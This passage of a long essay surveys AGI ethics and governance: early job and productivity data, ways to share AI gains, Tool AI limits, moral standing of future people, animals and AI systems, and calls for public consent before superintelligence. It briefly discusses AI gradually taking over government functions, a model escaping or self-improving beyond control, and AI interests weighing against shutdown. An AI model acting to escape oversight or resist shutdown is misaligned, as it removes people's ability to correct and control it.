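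Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution would move the problem from the economy to the state. Governments that depend on taxpayers have to listen to them, but a government would have leverage over citizens who lived on its payments. Automating the police and army would also remove the officers and soldiers who can now refuse an order. AI companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying, and AI systems might influence what voters believe. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind countries that didn't.

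Norway shows that a democracy can collect an enormous windfall and keep it for the public. That does not settle the argument, because Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff their own ministries and army. No democracy has yet governed a population whose labour it did not need. The example of pensioners does not settle it either, because they live among working people who expect to grow old themselves and so have a reason to protect pensions.

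The pessimists' prediction, though, depends on democracy weakening before voters act, and they give no strong reason to expect that order. Competition between states might discourage a tax of 42%, but it could hardly rule out one of 6%. If the tax funded monthly payments to every household, it would also give millions of people a reason to defend it. The danger is greatest if voters wait to act until the companies and security services no longer need them.

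None of this helps people in countries without a frontier lab. A Kenyan whose work moves to a data centre in Texas cannot vote in US elections. Her government can tax what the AI company sells in Kenya, but it has little power to tax the rest of the company's profits. On this point, the pessimistic argument holds even if every democracy stays healthy.

### What has happened to jobs and output so far

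The most detailed figures on jobs come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses monthly records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over, and follows employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

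The study found no general loss of jobs. Employment across the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If young workers in the exposed groups had kept pace with those in the other three, there would be 110 of them for every 89 now employed, a gap of 19%, which is the study's headline figure. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and it is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to support a worker. Base pay has changed little.

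Several economists doubt that AI is why recent graduates are struggling to find work. The Harvard economist David Deming, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and suspects remote work. According to the same article, a New York Fed analysis linked graduate unemployment to remote jobs rather than AI. Employ America notes that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, when recent graduates' position had already been worsening for years. A paper from the Economic Innovation Group (2026) calls the AI diagnosis flawed. The Economic Policy Institute argues in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI.

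These objections make it hard to blame AI for the early part of the decline, but they are weaker against the later part. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work or leave out technology firms. A general slump among the young doesn't explain it either, because the researchers compare young people in exposed jobs with young people in other jobs. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The researchers call their results early indicators and do not claim to have measured an effect of AI.

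The pattern of less entry-level hiring and few dismissals fits the beginning of the process that Drago and Laine described in April 2025, but nothing in the data yet resembles the later steps.

AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before many people had such tools. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, recorded 180% more sets of changes, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more finished releases. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately,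 but total use of new apps didn't increase.

The reason, according to Demirer and colleagues, is that people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. This number measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and a value below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. A simple case shows what 0.25 implies. Let A be the amount of code, H the human effort that follows, and give them equal weight:

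output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3).

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. If code then becomes unlimited while human effort stays the same, output rises only to about 1.26. In a competitive market, almost all of the income would go to the people doing the remaining work, so labour's share of income would rise.

This is good news for workers, but it is poor evidence about AGI. A system that could also review the code, choose the product and find the buyers would replace H, and nothing in the formula would then keep wages up. Kulveit and colleagues include a simulation, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation advances, then collapse shortly before it is complete. Both optimists and pessimists would therefore expect steady wages today. The evidence also comes from software, AI's most advanced application, and the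 GitHub data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

### Ways to share the gains

Market wages might not spread the gains from AGI, so several proposals would distribute them in other ways. In a windfall commitment, a company promises in advance to give away profits above some very high level. OpenAI once had a version of this. It capped investors' returns, and profits above the cap would have gone to the world. Drago and Laine noted in April 2025 that the company was changing its structure to remove such limits, and it completed the change that October.

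A company's promise to share windfall profits is of little use if the company can withdraw it when it begins to cost money. To be enforceable, the promise would need a named beneficiary with the right to sue, such as a public trust, and a rule that the company cannot amend it alone. It would also need a definition of profit that includes subsidiaries' earnings and money spent on more computing power. Otherwise a company could grow enormously for decades without reporting a windfall.

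Under public ownership, the state or a public fund holds part of the companies. Supporters argue that AI systems learn from what all of humanity has written, so everybody has a claim on the proceeds. The usual model is Norway's oil fund, which holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway could tax its oil because the oil lay in Norwegian waters, but a fund that waited for AGI would have to buy shares at prices that already reflected it. A government could acquire shares more cheaply before then, for instance by letting companies pay some taxes in shares. A government with a large stake would also profit from rapid deployment, which would create a conflict of interest if it regulated the same companies.

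A capital grant gives each citizen shares or money directly. Their income doesn't depend on next year's budget, which partly answers the worry about people who live on state payments. But people who need cash would sell their shares early, and ownership would become concentrated again. A ban on selling would prevent this but limit their freedom. Ordinary shareholders also have little control over a company whose founders keep most of the votes, so a grant could protect people's income without giving them more power. Drago and Laine want to go further and give people AI systems that act for them individually, so that they have something to bargain with.

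All three depend on courts and governments that still answer to the public. That is a reason to transfer the assets before AGI arrives, while the labs need workers, investors, building permits and political goodwill. Sharing the gains across borders would also take treaties, because a national fund normally pays only that country's citizens.

### Building tools instead of AGI

Anthony Aguirre would prefer not to create the problem. He is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth of skill) and high intelligence. Existing systems have one or two of these properties to a high degree. A system with all three could replace a person completely, and he thinks the companies want this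 because it would let them capture part of the $100 trillion the world economy produces each year.

He proposes to build what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable but never combines all three properties at a superhuman level. A program that designs proteins doesn't need to run a company, and a medical assistant can be very knowledgeable and still leave decisions to a doctor. In his view such tools could deliver most of what people hope for from AGI in medicine, science and education. Governments would enforce the limit in four ways:

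- They would measure and report the computing power that goes into training and running AI.
- They would cap that computing power by law and through features built into the chips, which only a handful of companies make.
- They would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and exempt developers of more limited ones.
- They would demand stronger proof of safety from more dangerous systems before anyone builds or releases them.

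The proposal would preserve much of people's bargaining power, because tools need users, but it wouldn't guarantee their wages. If software lets one analyst do the work of ten, the other nine keep their jobs only if customers want about ten times as much analysis. The young workers in the ADP data are losing ground while companies mostly sell what Aguirre would call tools. He acknowledges that tools would be disruptive, and he wants public and non-profit AI development and new ways to distribute the gains.

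It is also unclear how much medical progress would be lost without AGI. Aguirre claims that tools can produce the beneficial technologies without it, but the very long lives in Bostrom's calculation depend on superintelligence, and nobody has shown that specialised systems would achieve them about as quickly. The limits would also be hard to maintain, because companies earn more from systems that work without supervision and would keep adding autonomy to general models. Researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the permitted computing power, so regulators would have to lower the cap repeatedly, against the wishes of some of the richest companies in the world.

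Aguirre doesn't want to rule out AGI forever. He would allow more powerful and independent systems once scientists know how to make them safe and institutions can govern them, but only if humanity as a whole deliberately chose to build them.

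## Do future people, animals and AI systems count?

Aguirre would leave the choice about AGI to humanity as a whole. That would include far more people than any frontier lab consults, but people not yet born, animals, and any AI systems that turn out to have interests of their own could not take part. AGI could change their lives as much as it changes the lives of the people deciding.

### A vote for everyone on everything

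The usual argument for counting future people, animals and AI systems starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code. It illustrates the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but nobody outside the United States has a democratic way to object. A farmer in Bangladesh is in much the same position when a company in San Francisco trains AGI.

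The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he listed its awkward results. If people who pay more tax have more at stake, they should perhaps get more votes. A Latin American friend told him, half seriously, that his own people should be allowed to vote in US elections.

The philosopher Robert Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that the principle of giving everyone affected by a decision a say in it is incoherent unless it covers everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. Counting only the people a decision actually affects is circular, because their right to vote would then depend on the result. Suppose a country votes on whether to build an AGI that would replace translators abroad. If it votes yes, the translators lose their jobs and should have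 had a say, but if it votes no, nothing changes for them and they had no claim to one.

Goodin concludes that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything, because almost any government could put almost anything on its agenda. He sees no harm in including too many people, because those with no stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. This argument assumes that people vote purely on their interests. He grants that such a democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about strangers.

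A much weaker version of the principle is enough for AGI. The companies themselves say AGI will affect everyone, so Goodin's argument about possible agendas isn't needed to show that everyone has a stake. Fung and Gray also describe weaker kinds of influence than a vote, such as legally requiring decision-makers to review how their decisions affect outsiders.

*Defining the demos* (2012) raises a different objection. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and not everyone with interests is an agent. A pig has an interest in avoiding pain but cannot help to govern. On this view, it is more useful to ask what limits any decision-maker must respect than to ask who decides. Goodin holds a similar view, because he thinks those who can't vote are owed equivalent protections, which majorities may not vote away.

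### Why future people might justify a very long wait

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what follows if future lives count as much as present ones, more than twenty years before he calculated what risks people alive today should accept. He begins with the case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains perhaps 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at a time. Each century of delay in settling it therefore means about that many fewer lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run human minds, he estimates, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. Someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

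Bostrom argues that the opposite follows. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If surviving would give humanity a billion good years, all equally valuable, then raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 1% of that, or ten million expected years. A fifty-year wait that cut the extinction risk from AGI from 10% to 9% would therefore lose about 45 expected years and gain about ten million.

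He therefore tells utilitarians to minimise existential risk, by which he means the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The argument supports almost any delay that makes AGI safer. But it would count against a permanent ban if humanity could not reach the stars without AGI, because the ban would then cause such a loss.

The argument depends on giving distant lives nearly their full value. Bostrom says it still holds with some discounting, but the discount would have to be tiny. At 3% a year, the rate he tried in his 2026 paper, a billion equally good years are worth only about 33 years today, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of about four months. Utilitarians usually reply that a life doesn't matter less because it comes later.

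The main objection is that merely possible people have no claim to be created, so the 10^23 who never existed would not be victims of extinction. Bostrom's later calculation uses this person-affecting view, and the best wait for people alive today was usually a few years. If all future people count, as in the earlier paper, waiting thousands of years would be worthwhile for a small gain in safety.

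Taken strictly, the objection removes more than a duty to create people. A policy on AGI would change who meets whom and when they have children, so different policies would lead to different people being alive in 2200. As Bostrom notes, hardly anything we do therefore makes a particular future person better or worse off. Suppose a government launches an AGI that serves everyone well until 2150, then keeps their descendants in servitude, in lives only just worth living. On the strict view, those descendants could not complain that the policy made them worse off, because they would never have existed under a better one.

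In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö welcomes the result that we cannot affect people several generations away, because it means the all-affected principle doesn't require us to involve them. Goodin says our choices certainly affect the interests of future generations. They disagree mostly about whether "affecting" someone means affecting a particular individual or whoever happens to be alive.

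Most people would want to condemn the servitude, and they can do so without accepting Bostrom's figures. They can consistently hold that nobody has a claim to exist but that whoever does exist has a claim to a decent life. That view gives present people a strong reason not to launch an AGI that would ruin later lives, but much less reason to prefer a future of a billion years to one of ten thousand.

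### What AGI could do to animals

Animals raise fewer puzzles of this kind because billions of them are alive now, but people who write about AI have mostly ignored them. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, the philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Tse Yip Fai (2023) found that only 7 of more than 200 papers and books on AI ethics and alignment discussed animals. Only one of 72 statements of AI principles did, and it came from the Serbian government. The welfare of conscious machines came up far more often, although such machines were still hypothetical.

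They argue that AI ethics should cover animals because animals matter morally and AI affects them. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) summarises their examples, which include self-driving cars that encounter an animal on the road and AI systems that run factory farms.

Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, classify the ways in which AI can affect animals:

- Intentionally, as when a system manages the conditions inside a closed farm.
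- Unintentionally, as when an automated car hits an animal it failed to recognise.
- Directly, as when a machine identifies and kills a "pest" species.
- Indirectly, as when a chatbot describes some animals as worthless and its users come to treat them worse.

The categories overlap, since somebody intends the machine to kill pests. A company could test for many of the direct effects before releasing a system. Indirect effects, which work through attitudes and prices, are much harder to foresee.

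The harm could be largest in farming. AI systems can already feed each animal according to its weight and habits, and listen for coughs and watch for lameness day and night in herds too large for any farmer to check. This could make animals healthier, but it could also let farms crowd in more of them, because disease would limit crowding less. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pigs in a barn fall ill each year, and that early detection halves the rate. The owner could keep 1,000 pigs and have 50 cases, or keep 2,000 in half the space each and have the same 100 cases as before.

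Multi-storey indoor farms with many times the usual number of animals already exist. Coghlan and colleagues say AI could help such farms spread under commercial pressure, but they don't present it as a proven cause of their growth. Few people in the industry seem to be looking for the problem. In *Seen but overlooked*, the animal scientist Mona Giersberg (2026) reports that colleagues often consider cameras and microphones purely good for animals because the animals don't notice them.

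The clearest benefit would come from replacing animal experiments. Coghlan and colleagues cite research on AI simulations of human bodily systems, which could replace animal studies that often predict human reactions badly. Drug companies would have their own reasons to switch if the simulations were cheaper and more accurate. The record so far is mixed, because many animals suffered and died while Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, developed its brain implant.

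Farms confine billions of animals, while laboratories use millions a year. A slight worsening of farm conditions could therefore do more harm than ending every animal experiment would do good. AI may speed up the development of plant-based meat, but this would help farmed animals only if people bought it. People usually eat more meat as they grow richer, so if AGI makes people richer, it could be bad for animals.

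Coghlan and colleagues respond to the common view that human interests come first. They argue that human and animal interests often coincide, for instance in preventing new flu viruses from spreading out of crowded farms, and that protecting animals can require little sacrifice from people, as some laws against cruelty show. Their argument is convincing for such precautions, but it doesn't settle what to do if AGI would cure cancer and double the number of caged hens.

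Official documents have begun to mention the issue. The EU's AI Act leaves animals out, but its voluntary code of practice lists risks to "non-human welfare" among those companies should consider. The Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI, which the University of Montréal developed after consulting citizens, requires AI to allow the wellbeing of all sentient beings to grow.

### Whether AI systems could have interests

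Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that some AI systems may realistically be moral patients, or beings that matter for their own sake, by about 2035. They say an AI system might become one by being conscious, meaning that it has experiences, or by being robustly agentic, meaning roughly that it plans, reasons and chooses in ways that give it aims of its own.

Each route needs a moral premise and a factual one. For consciousness, the moral premise is that being conscious is enough to matter morally. The factual premise is that certain computations are enough for consciousness and that AI systems will soon perform them. One candidate is a global workspace, which makes information available to many specialised processes at once. Long and colleagues claim only that nobody can responsibly dismiss this argument, not that any of it is true.

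Someone who gives each of the three claims about consciousness a one-in-three chance ends up with about a 4% chance that all three are true. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company that has trained one can run a great many copies. Even a 4% chance that millions of copies are suffering is a serious matter.

Long and colleagues ask companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. Anthropic has gone furthest among the examples in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It published a welfare assessment with its Claude Opus 4 model and lets some models end persistently abusive conversations. Kyle Fish, a main author of the 2024 report, had joined the company by then. These measures cost Anthropic very little, so they are weak evidence of what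 it would do if a model's interests conflicted with revenue.

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) tries to make the question easier to answer. It starts from sentientism, the view that only beings with good or bad experiences matter morally. It proposes that researchers study valence rather than consciousness, meaning whether a system's states are positive or negative. A system without such states would have no welfare even if it were conscious. But if researchers found something that worked like pain, they would still need to know whether the system felt it.

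*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) breaks the uncertainty into smaller questions. One is which thing would be the moral patient when a person talks to a chatbot. If it is the trained model, there is one patient however many people use it, but if it is each running copy, there could be millions, and closing a conversation might matter morally.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, the best-known sceptic in this debate, thinks conscious AI is far off and may be impossible, though he considers it unwise to rule it out. He worries more that people will see consciousness where there is none. They could then obstruct efforts to control dangerous systems, spend money on the welfare of objects, or become emotionally dependent on a product. Long and colleagues agree that mistakes in either direction could do grave harm, so they think erring on the side of caution is not the simple option it is with animals.

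The public is unsure too. According to Humanist Perspectives' *AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right* (2023), the Sentience Institute's survey on artificial intelligence, morality and sentience (AIMS) found that about 20% of the US public thought existing AI systems were sentient, and that people generally opposed developing sentient machines. They may have opposed this out of fear of the machines rather than concern for them. Another survey, which Long and colleagues cite, found most people willing to give language models some chance of being conscious. The results are compatible, because a person can think something is possible without believing it. The AIMS figures are three years old, and today's systems are far more capable.

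### Creating beings that may have interests

AGI could make every human healthier and richer while running as a billion copies that suffer. A survey of human benefits would not reveal the suffering, which might be hardest to detect in a perfectly obedient system. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue human goals, would not settle whether it was right to create them either. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, treats what we would owe such systems as a separate question. He draws on the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who compare the makers of AI to parents, who owe their child more than they owe a stranger because they brought it into existence without its consent and shaped what it is like.

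Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be bad for any species that has it, since horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years and humans already threaten their own survival after 300,000. This part of his paper is speculative, but the comparison with parents doesn't depend on it.

The objection to Bostrom's argument about future people also applies to AI. If nobody has a claim to be created, a company wrongs no AI by deciding not to build a conscious one, but it does wrong a system that it builds and that then suffers. Waiting could still harm humans, such as patients who might have received a cure sooner. Once a conscious system exists, Long and colleagues' difficulty applies, because restricting it and trusting it are both dangerous.

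The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has therefore called for a global moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson opposes building machines that we would owe anything to because they would divert resources from people. A company could follow both proposals and still build AGI if researchers could show that the design had no experiences. Nobody currently knows how to show that, so following Metzinger's proposal strictly would also mean giving up a good deal of ordinary AI research.

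### Who could speak for them

Goodin first suggests giving people who cannot vote a guardian, like those courts appoint for young heirs. Guardians work well when they know and love the person they represent, as most parents do, but they work badly over long periods. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts thirty years, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, about 300 years from now. (Goodin gives 256, but ten doublings make 1,024.) Nobody can feel a parent's concern for so many strangers, each of whom has about as many other ancestors equally related to them.

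For the distant future, Goodin prefers a public office, such as an ombudsman or reserved seats in parliament. The law creating the office would have to list what the state must do for later generations and must not do to them, so that the office-holder could bring complaints. A majority could still abolish the office or ignore it. Goodin says this would be undemocratic even if every vote followed the rules, but that is a moral argument and wouldn't protect the office.

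Animals can at least show what they dislike. Giersberg suggests watching how they respond to a technology, such as an automatic feeder, and having behavioural biologists interpret the results. Vets, welfare scientists, ethicists and animal charities could then argue the animals' case together. They would argue it better than most politicians, though some of these advocates earn their living from farms or laboratories.

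A model's statements about its own feelings depend on its training, and the company that trains it can make it claim or deny having them. Long and colleagues even advise companies to make sure their models treat the subject seriously. So although AI systems seem the easiest to consult because they can talk, a guardian for them would need access to a model's internal workings and training records. The company that profits from the model should not appoint the guardian.

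The philosopher Jonathan Birch, a contributor to the 2024 report, proposes in *The Edge of Sentience* that scientists first judge whether a being might realistically be sentient. A panel of ordinary citizens chosen by lot would then decide which precautions are proportionate, and so how much the public should give up to protect that being. This makes sense because scientists cannot determine through research how many delayed cures would be justified to avoid a small chance of machine suffering.

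A panel cannot replace a guardian, however, because every member is a living human who may want cheaper meat or a cure for a parent's dementia. Guardians could argue before the panel, but they would often oppose one another. A guardian for future people would want years of harsh testing and a reliable way to shut AGI down, while a guardian for the AI system might object to both.

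## Must society agree before development goes on?

A citizens' panel or a guardian for future people could affect AGI only if companies had to wait for its verdict, and at present they don't. The best-known call to make them wait is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

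### Two conditions and no procedure

The Statement has more than 70,000 signatures. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and several evangelical leaders. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the organisers also recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, hoping to reach Trump's supporters. The campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans has since copied both conditions almost word for word into its *Say No To Reckless AI*. A teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders back a related text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*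 (2026).

People who disagree about nearly everything else could sign the Statement partly because it is so short. It gives no threshold for "strong" buy-in and no way to measure it. If 60% of Americans came to favour superintelligence while 60% of Indians opposed it, nobody could tell from the Statement whether the prohibition should end. It also leaves open whether a poll would be enough or a parliament would have to vote, and what would happen if the public changed its mind after a lab had started.

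The prohibition also covers only superintelligence. The Statement's preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the press release requires only "most" tasks. Under either definition, a company could build an AGI that did the work of an average employee in every office in the world without violating the prohibition.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the statement's vagueness. Ball thinks any workable version would require a global body with essentially unchecked power, which most signatories would not want. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to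 enforce.

Tegmark is right that a demand can come before a definition. But in his example, nobody proposed to allow child labour again once the public agreed. The Statement does set conditions for lifting its prohibition, and somebody would eventually have to decide whether they had been met. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the text had said "never". The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how the research needed to show safety would go on. thezvi, who signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

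Like the two demands of the 2023 letter, the two conditions can also conflict. A large majority might vote to risk building superintelligence before scientists had judged it safe. The signatories would still forbid building it, so they want more than democratic control.

### Authority to begin

The case for public approval applies even if AGI is safe. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) calls for a democratic "greenlight", a decision on whether anyone should build AGI, in addition to guardrails on how companies build it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alex Pascal, who advised President Biden on AI policy, argue that the people are sovereign in a democracy and should govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. A few people at a few companies are making a choice that could transform everyone's economy, politics and culture, and no company board can represent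 all the people affected.

Even some supporters of AGI accept part of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allies to build advanced AI, but concedes that the changes may be "so profound as to require democratic consent".

The companies do consult the public, but Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic input from democratic control, because whoever invites the input also decides which questions are open. For example, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide its Claude models. The newsletter Obsolete dismissed this in November 2026 as little more than market research, since participants could adjust the product but not reject it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that publishing such principles tells readers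 what the company has decided but gives them no power to hold it to account.

The newsletter Obsolete argues that a legitimate process for a technology this transformative would start by deciding whether to build it. Amodei had just insisted, in reply to an Axios report, that he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. The newsletter notes that in September he told CBS that a combination of elected governments might one day exercise "some kind of joint governance", which would take years to arrange, yet he has written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, governments would get their say after the decision to build it had been made.

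Defenders of the companies can answer that nobody voted on electricity or the internet. The shipping container led old docks to close and factories to move overseas, but it would be strange to say its inventor needed a referendum. Free societies usually let people try things and let legislatures deal with the results.

The replies vary in strength. One is that governments were involved from the start. Barkett cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who shows that public money paid for much of the research behind the internet, GPS and deep learning. That funding gives the public a claim to some of the proceeds, but governments that funded computer networks in the 1960s were hardly agreeing to everything that followed. In another reply, the journalist Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox in 2024 that inventors often decided alone because consulting millions of people was impractical before mass communication,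 and that none of those inventions threatened to wipe out humanity.

The best reply is that voters kept control of electricity after it arrived. Cities and states fixed prices, licensed suppliers and, in many countries, took over the companies. People can tolerate not having voted beforehand if they can still change course later, but Lazar and Pascal doubt that they could with AGI. A system that was better than people at most cognitive tasks would also be better at designing and enforcing rules. Officials would have good reason to let it run agencies, then choose which problems to tackle, and finally set priorities. This could happen without any machine rebelling. Lazar and Pascal add that people assigned to supervise automated systems have a poor record of intervening when needed.

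Voters could pass laws against such delegation, so the loss of control is a risk rather than a certainty. But that risk still weakens the comparison with electricity, and the companies' own forecasts weaken it further.

Whether the argument from authority applies to training a model depends on what training does to other people. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) examines the power that social media and search companies already have over how people connect. Lazar thinks this power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it. Releasing AGI into every workplace would plainly give a company this kind of power over other people's lives. Training a model inside a sealed data centre would do so only if the model might escape or improve itself beyond anyone's control. The argument from authority alone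 therefore supports public approval before release more strongly than before training. Extending it to training requires showing either that training is itself dangerous or that nobody will be able to refuse the finished product.

### Consent to the risk

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* compares the labs to a neighbour who experiments with highly combustible chemicals in his flat. You would call the police without waiting for an explosion, because he has no right to expose you to the danger. Obsolete similarly argues that Amodei gambled with other people's lives without their consent when he chose to build a technology that he believed might cause human extinction.

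Samuel gives three reasons to reject the reply that hundreds of millions of users have consented by using the products. Most users know little about the costs, many feel that they will fall behind at work if they refuse, and using a chatbot to edit a letter doesn't mean approving of a machine that outperforms all humans. Even informed and willing users could consent only for themselves, and people who have never used a chatbot would die in the same catastrophe.

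The objection that requiring consent would give everyone a veto is harder to answer. If the labs needed permission from all eight billion people, one refusal would stop them. Driving, flying and power stations would fail the same test, since they endanger bystanders who never agreed to them. A delay would also need everyone's consent, and a dying patient who hopes for a cure has not given it.

Philosophers who write about imposed risk have therefore mostly replaced actual consent with a weaker requirement. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint anyone has against the alternatives. We don't add up small benefits to many people, and an objection alone doesn't defeat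 a principle.

Scanlon held in that book that a low probability of harm does not weaken the harmed person's complaint, though it affects how much care the other party had to take. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues instead that we should judge a risky policy by each person's prospects beforehand. This explains why a vaccination programme can be right when it improves every child's prospects, even if it is nearly certain to fail to protect a few of them.

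On Frick's approach, the answer for AGI depends on who gains. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, but if it succeeds, the old woman and the young man from the discussion of Bostrom would each live twenty years longer.

| Person | Expected years without AGI | Expected years with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with 5 years left, who would gain 20 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Man with 60 years left, who would gain 20 | 60 | 56 |
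| Man with 60 years left, who would gain nothing | 60 | 42 |

The man who would gain twenty years from the treatment loses four if the launch goes ahead, while the woman loses 12.5 if it doesn't, so her complaint is stronger than his. But if the treatment never reaches him, he loses eighteen years and his complaint is stronger than hers. Many philosophers would also give more weight to imposing a harm than to withholding a benefit, which would strengthen his complaint in either case. So a launch that is reasonable when everyone shares the gains can wrong people when only some do.

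Sven Ove Hansson reaches a similar result by a different argument. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can meet this criterion because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel. Frontier AI development is harder to justify this way because the labs endanger everyone, and hardly anyone imposes a comparable danger on them. Society often makes those who impose one-sided risks pay for the damage, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and extinction would leave no one to compensate.

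The demand for consent therefore doesn't justify an individual right of refusal. People can still demand that the labs take every reasonable precaution, and that those who bear the risk share in the gains and have some way to contest the arrangement. Nothing currently guarantees any of these, so the neighbour still has good reason to complain.

### Who has to prove the case

Klotz would require those who want AGI to show that its risks are manageable, instead of requiring opponents to show that they are not. He says that this is not a ban. It reverses the rule that applies in most of life, where people may do what nobody has shown to be harmful. Klotz appeals to the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions against serious or irreversible harm.

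The second step doesn't follow from the first. The wording Klotz calls the strongest closely resembles the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, and it only rules out one excuse for doing nothing. A government could accept it, fund safety research and let the labs keep building. Putting the burden of proof on the developer requires a stronger principle, such as the one a group of scientists and activists adopted at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998.

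In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the stronger principle rules out every option, because inaction has risks too. A regulator who demands more proof before approving a drug protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die without treatment. If everything that might cause serious harm must be proven safe, then delay must be proven safe as well. AGI is an especially clear case, because if it would bring the cures its developers promise, people will die while society waits.

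Klotz calls a version of this the most compelling objection to his own view. An intelligent species might be able to deflect an asteroid or stop a pandemic, while a species like the horseshoe crab cannot. He answers that no species has shown that it can prevent its own extinction, and that humans have so far created such dangers faster than they have learned to control them. His evidence covers one species over a few decades, which is too little to prove that AGI would add more danger than it removed, but it does show that the benefit is as speculative as the harm.

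Sunstein is right that caution does not always mean standing still, but a needless delay is easier to correct than a fatal decision to go ahead. If society waits ten years and AGI turns out to have been safe, people will have died who might have lived, but the survivors can still build it. If society goes ahead and everyone dies, nobody is left to correct the mistake. For catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, Sunstein himself would give particular weight to the worst outcome, as long as regulators also consider the drawbacks of the precautions.

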